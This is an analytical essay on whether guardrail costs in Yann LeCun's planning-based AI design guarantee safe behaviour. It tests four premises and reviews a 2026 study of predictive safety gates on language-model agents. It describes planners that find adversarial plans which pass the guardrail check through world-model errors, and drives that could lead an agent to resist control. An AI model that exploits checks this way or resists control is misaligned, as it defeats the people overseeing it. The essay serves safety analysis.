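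LeCun made the claim most directly in July 2025, in a public conversation with the journalist Nicholas Thompson. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025), he said of future systems that "by construction, they will have to abide by those guardrails". He repeated the claim in February 2026 in a reply to the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who had argued for AI systems that make predictions without pursuing goals. The blog post *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* reproduces the reply. The website of LeCun's company, AMI Labs, describes agents that plan "subject to safety guardrails" and calls the company's systems controllable and safe, but does not say that they must obey the guardrails.

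"Subject to" implies hard constraints, but the slides describe costs that the agent adds up and minimizes. With finite weights, the lowest-cost plan can include a violation even if a feasible plan exists. The claim is more plausible if the guardrails are hard constraints, or penalties large enough to have the same effect, so the rest of this section assumes one or the other.

### Four premises

The words "by construction" are accurate about the search, which always takes the guardrail costs into account. For the agent's behaviour to be safe as well, four premises have to hold:

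- *Specification:* the guardrail cost is zero only when the condition that the designers intended holds.
- *Search:* if some plan meets the guardrails in the model, the search returns such a plan.
- *Model:* a plan that meets the guardrails in the model also meets them when the agent carries it out.
- *Fallback:* if the search returns no such plan, the agent does something safe.

Together they cover every case, because the agent either carries out a plan that is safe in the world or takes a safe fallback action. If any of them fails, the agent can break a guardrail while working as designed.

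The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes disputes the specification premise. He argues that LeCun's position paper describes the contents of the intrinsic cost in only a few vague phrases, and that nobody knows how to write a cost that would reliably make a capable agent care about people or accept their control. Some of the drives the paper suggests, such as curiosity and avoiding hunger, could give the agent a reason to resist control. LeCun partly agrees. In the conversation with Thompson, he called designing objectives and guardrails "not a solved problem", though he considered it feasible.

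Suppose that engineers solve it and write a guardrail cost that judges every real state correctly. The other three premises still have to hold.

### Missing a safe plan

The search premise is not true of every nonconvex problem. Local solvers failed to find solutions to solvable parking problems, and sampling planners drove into avoidable obstacles.

Replanning is one defence, because it gives the agent more chances to find the safe route. But each search usually starts from the previous plan, so the failures are not independent. If the search fails every time in one scene out of 1,000, replanning cannot bring the failure rate below 0.1%.

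Better optimizers also help, and future agents may have far more computing power for planning than today's robots.

A third defence does not need the search premise for safety. Before acting, the agent can evaluate its plan's guardrail costs and reject the plan if any of them is above zero. This takes one pass through the world model, however hard the search was. If the search misses a plan, the agent then loses time or leaves the task unfinished, but the miss does not by itself break a guardrail. LeCun's 2023 slides describe only minimization, which returns the lowest-cost plan even if that plan breaks a guardrail, but the check would be easy to add.

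With the check in place, safety depends on the model and the fallback. Let $m$ be the chance that no plan passes, $f$ the chance that the fallback action is then unsafe, and $e$ the chance that a plan that passes breaks a guardrail in the world. The chance of a violation per decision is

$$m f+(1-m)\,e$$

In the driving study by Hajieghrary and colleagues, 0.58% of solves failed. Suppose $m$ has that value, the fallback is unsafe in 1% of cases, and 0.1% of accepted plans go wrong. The total is then 0.105%, nearly all of it from accepted plans. Reducing solver failures tenfold lowers the total only to 0.1005%, while reducing model errors tenfold lowers it to about 0.016%.

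The slides suggest training a fast policy to imitate the actions that planning finds, then using it either alone or to start a new search. When the policy acts alone, it bypasses both the search and the check, and nothing minimizes the guardrail costs at that moment. The robot-arm network that Pillitteri and Bemporad trained on a solver's answers shows the risk, since it exceeded torque limits that the solver had respected. Using the policy only to start a search avoids this problem.

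### When more search makes the agent less safe

More search helps if the model is accurate. If the model is flawed, more search also gives the planner more chances to find an adversarial plan, one that passes the guardrail check in the model's predictions but violates the guardrail in the real world.

Both effects appear in a simple example. Suppose that 1% of randomly drawn plans are safe and 0.01% are unsafe but pass the check because the model mispredicts them. All other plans fail the check. Suppose also that the mispredicted plans are shortcuts that score better than any safe plan, so the planner picks one whenever it draws one. With $K$ independent samples, the chance that the planner returns a safe plan is

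$$(1-0.0001)^K-(1-0.0101)^K$$

The first term is the chance of drawing no mispredicted plan, and the second is the chance of drawing no plan that passes.

| Samples | Returns a safe plan (%) | Returns an unsafe plan (%) | Finds no plan that passes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 62.8 | 1.0 | 36.2 |
| 460 | 94.6 | 4.5 | 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 90.5 | 9.5 | below 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 36.8 | 63.2 | 0 |

The chance of a safe plan peaks at about 460 samples. The chance of an unsafe plan rises from the start, so an agent with a safe fallback would be safest with the smallest search, although it would often get nothing done. If the model predicted every plan correctly, 1,000 samples would find a safe plan more than 99.99% of the time, and further samples would do no harm. Adding computing power to the search therefore does not settle whether LeCun's claim is true.

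The example is pessimistic, because real mispredicted plans do not always look better than safe ones. Tian and colleagues counted missed goals in their tests and found adversarial rates from 0% to 68%.

LeCun's 2023 slides list "planning with inaccurate world models" among the problems to solve, along with keeping the planner away from bad plans in uncertain parts of the space.

The natural way to defend the model premise is to make the agent plan cautiously. In the slides, the world model can take an extra input, called a latent variable, for what the agent cannot know in advance. Each value gives a different plausible future, and the agent can minimize either its average cost across these futures or its cost in the worst one. Suppose a risky plan lowers the task cost by 1 but has a 1% chance of a guardrail cost of 50. The average guardrail cost is 0.5, which is less than the reduction in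 task cost, so an agent that minimizes average cost accepts the plan. An agent that plans for the worst case counts the full 50 and rejects it.

Worst-case planning works only if the agent considers the bad future. If it samples 20 futures for each plan, it has an 82% chance of missing one that occurs 1% of the time. Out of ten plans with this risk, about eight would look safe, and the planner could choose any of them. Checking every value of the latent variable would prevent these misses, but it would not correct errors shared by every predicted future. For instance, the mislabelled positions in the Wall data made the model mispredict how far every action moves the agent.

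Wider margins also reject more good plans. At some point no plan passes, and then the agent's safety depends on its fallback.

### When no plan passes

A robot can often fall back on standing still or on the rest of an earlier verified plan. But the fallback premise requires a safe action in every state where the search might fail. The car from the first section, travelling at 20 m/s with a wall 15 m away, has no safe action. To satisfy the premise, the agent must never enter such a state, and terminal sets and barrier functions are designed to keep it out.

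In LeCun's design, the hard-wired intrinsic cost only scores states within the planning horizon, so the critic has to recognize states that break no rule now but will lead to a violation later. Because the critic is a trained network, protection against these dead ends depends on a learned estimate, even if the intrinsic cost is perfectly written.

Planning at several levels can also leave a planner with no acceptable plan. The slides give the example of a trip from New York University to Paris. The upper level plans to take a taxi to the airport, and the lower level plans how to get down to the street and hail one. Because the upper level leaves out details such as traffic, its plan can meet every guardrail even if the lower level finds no safe way to carry it out. Meta AI describes the upper level's actions as conditions that the lower level must satisfy. If the lower level cannot meet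 both a subgoal and a guardrail, it needs a way to reject the subgoal. Otherwise, the weights on the two costs determine whether it violates the subgoal or the guardrail.

### Actions that are not physical

LeCun also intends the design for digital assistants, which write messages, change files and make purchases. The remaining premises and their defences are weaker for these assistants in several ways.

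The premise that the model is accurate loses the most support. A robot's designers can compare a learned model with the laws of motion, but no equations predict how a customer will react to an email or how a change to one program will affect another. Margins are also harder to define. An engineer can add 10 cm to an obstacle's radius, but the rule "do not reveal private information" has no obvious unit of distance.

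In the chatbot version, the guardrail costs are computed on the planned numbers, but the user reads text that the language model generates from them. Unless a second check covers that text, it can break a guardrail even when the plan meets them all.

Replanning cannot undo an action such as sending an email, and stopping may be unsafe. Suppose an agent is moving a company's customer records to a new database and has deleted half of the old ones when every way of continuing fails the check. If it stops, the records are split between two systems, and it may be unable to restore the deleted ones. Doing nothing can also break a rule, such as one that requires the agent to send an alert within a minute.

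Digital work also has advantages over driving. A program has no momentum, so it can often pause for an hour with little harm. An agent can save backups or hold a message as a draft. Unlike a car, it can try an action on a copy of the system first and observe the result instead of relying on the model's prediction.

### A test with language-model agents

In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how much predictions help agents not built around cost minimization. A language model proposed each action, and a world model, also a language model, predicted whether the action would break a safety rule. In most tests, the same model filled both roles.

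The study compared three arrangements. In the first, the agent acted without a predictor. In the second, it could consult a predictor but could also ignore its prediction. In the third, a gate checked each eligible action and, if the prediction was bad, blocked the action and sent it back for revision. If the agent used up its allowed revisions, a preset option determined what happened next, so the designers of each system have to supply their own fallback.

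Four models worked on two sets of tasks, HarnessAudit and IS-Bench. HarnessAudit consists of digital workflows with limits on tools, files and the flow of information, and it scores safety and task completion from 0 to 100. IS-Bench consists of simulated household tasks. Its "confirmed safe success" is the percentage of runs in which the benchmark confirmed that the agent completed the task safely. Runs with an unclear safety result do not count as confirmed, so the remaining runs were not necessarily all unsafe.

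The table compares agents without a predictor to agents with the required check.

| Acting model | Digital safety score, without / with | Digital task completion, without / with | Household confirmed safe success (%), without / with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 / 85.1 | 83.6 / 82.4 | 23.0 / 22.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 / 72.2 | 88.1 / 88.2 | 20.4 / 33.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 / 74.5 | 85.7 / 77.3 | 28.3 / 21.2 |
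| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 / 78.3 | 89.8 / 85.2 | 27.5 / 26.0 |

In the digital workflows, the required check raised the safety score of all four models. Three of these gains are probably real, but Gemini's gain of 2.7 points may be due to chance, since Qwen's three runs without a predictor varied by 2 points, from 76.8 to 78.8. With the check, the models used about 6.3 times as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes) per task.

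In the household tasks, only Gemini clearly improved. GPT-5.6-Terra's results give an idea of the noise. When it was free to consult the predictor, it never did, yet its confirmed safe success was 22.0%, compared with 27.5% when it had no predictor. The small declines for Qwen and GPT-5.6-Terra in the table therefore mean little, and GLM's drop of 7 points is only slightly larger than this 5.5-point difference.

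Giving the agents the option to consult a predictor did not reliably help. In the digital workflows, they consulted it in 25% to 47% of runs. They changed their next action after about 90% of consultations, but the recorded rate of corrections from unsafe to safe was at most 20%.

Zhao and colleagues also had seven models predict risks in recorded runs, up to six actions ahead. Several detected far fewer of the risky actions beyond the first step, though their overall accuracy held up because most actions are safe.

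In a further experiment, Zhao and colleagues altered the predictions that Qwen received in the digital workflows. When they replaced the explanation with irrelevant text, the safety score rose by 3.5 points and task completion fell by 10.5. They conclude that the safety gains do not depend on the agent using the content of the prediction. However, they left the predictor's risk judgement intact, so the gate could still block actions rated as risky, and this blocking alone may account for the gains.

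With the risk judgements reversed as well, the safety score reached 90.1, but task completion fell to 13.7. Most proposed actions were probably safe, so the reversed gate would have blocked most of the work, and an agent that does little has few chances to break a rule. Safety scores should therefore be reported with completion scores, just as robot collision counts should be reported with timeouts.

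The test most relevant to the model premise replaced predictions with trial runs: the system executed each proposed action in a separate copy of the environment and checked the actual result. Qwen's safety score was 84.7, almost the same as with ordinary predictions, and violations still occurred. Each trial run covered only one action and applied only the available safety checks. A sequence of actions can pass at every step and still lead to a violation, as when the car holds its speed until it can no longer stop.

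In one household run with the required check, an agent pouring water tried a precaution that turned out to be impossible, then went back to pouring. The guardrail had identified a risk, but the agent had no safe alternative it could carry out.

The study's agents revise proposals in words rather than minimizing a cost over a whole plan, so the study does not test LeCun's design. A cost minimizer could not overlook a predicted violation the way these agents sometimes did, but it would still need a fallback and would still depend on predictions several steps ahead, where the tested predictors were weakest.

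### Compared with no explicit constraint

LeCun also defends his design by comparing it with current AI systems. In an April 2026 lecture, he said that almost none of today's AI agents can predict the outcomes of their actions, and that this might be dangerous (reported in Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026). In his reply to Bengio, he called language models unsafe because they have no objectives and only imitate the people who wrote their training text.

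Engineers can read an explicit guardrail cost, test it on recorded states, change it without retraining the whole agent, and log every case in which the best available plan violated the guardrail. Planners with a safety cost, such as SPOWL, also tend to cause less harm than planners without one.

Language-model agents can be careful even without a separate constraint. Zhao and colleagues describe runs without a predictor in which one agent switched off a fan before cleaning it and another considered checking with a supplier before authorizing a booking.

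One of LeCun's arguments against language models also applies to planners. If each word has a chance $e$ of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, the chance that an answer of $n$ words stays correct is

$$(1-e)^n$$

which shrinks toward zero as the answer gets longer. A controller that replans ten times per second makes 1,000 plans in 100 seconds. If each plan has a 0.1% chance of causing a violation, the chance of getting through those 100 seconds without one is 37%. The formula assumes that errors are independent and that nothing corrects them. A planner can often recover by replanning, but a language model can also notice a mistake and correct it.

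A guardrail cost can thus make an agent safer without guaranteeing that the agent obeys it. LeCun made this weaker kind of claim in the same conversation with Thompson, when he compared the chance of an AI system harming people to the chance that the next jetliner you board will blow up. Thompson objected that aviation is among the most heavily regulated industries. LeCun replied that AI systems for medical diagnosis and driver assistance also need testing and official approval.

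The jetliner comparison is about a failure rate, so engineers could support it with test results even if none of the four premises holds perfectly. To show with 95% confidence that an agent breaks a guardrail in fewer than one in a million tasks, they would need about three million independent tasks without a violation, under conditions similar to those of actual use.
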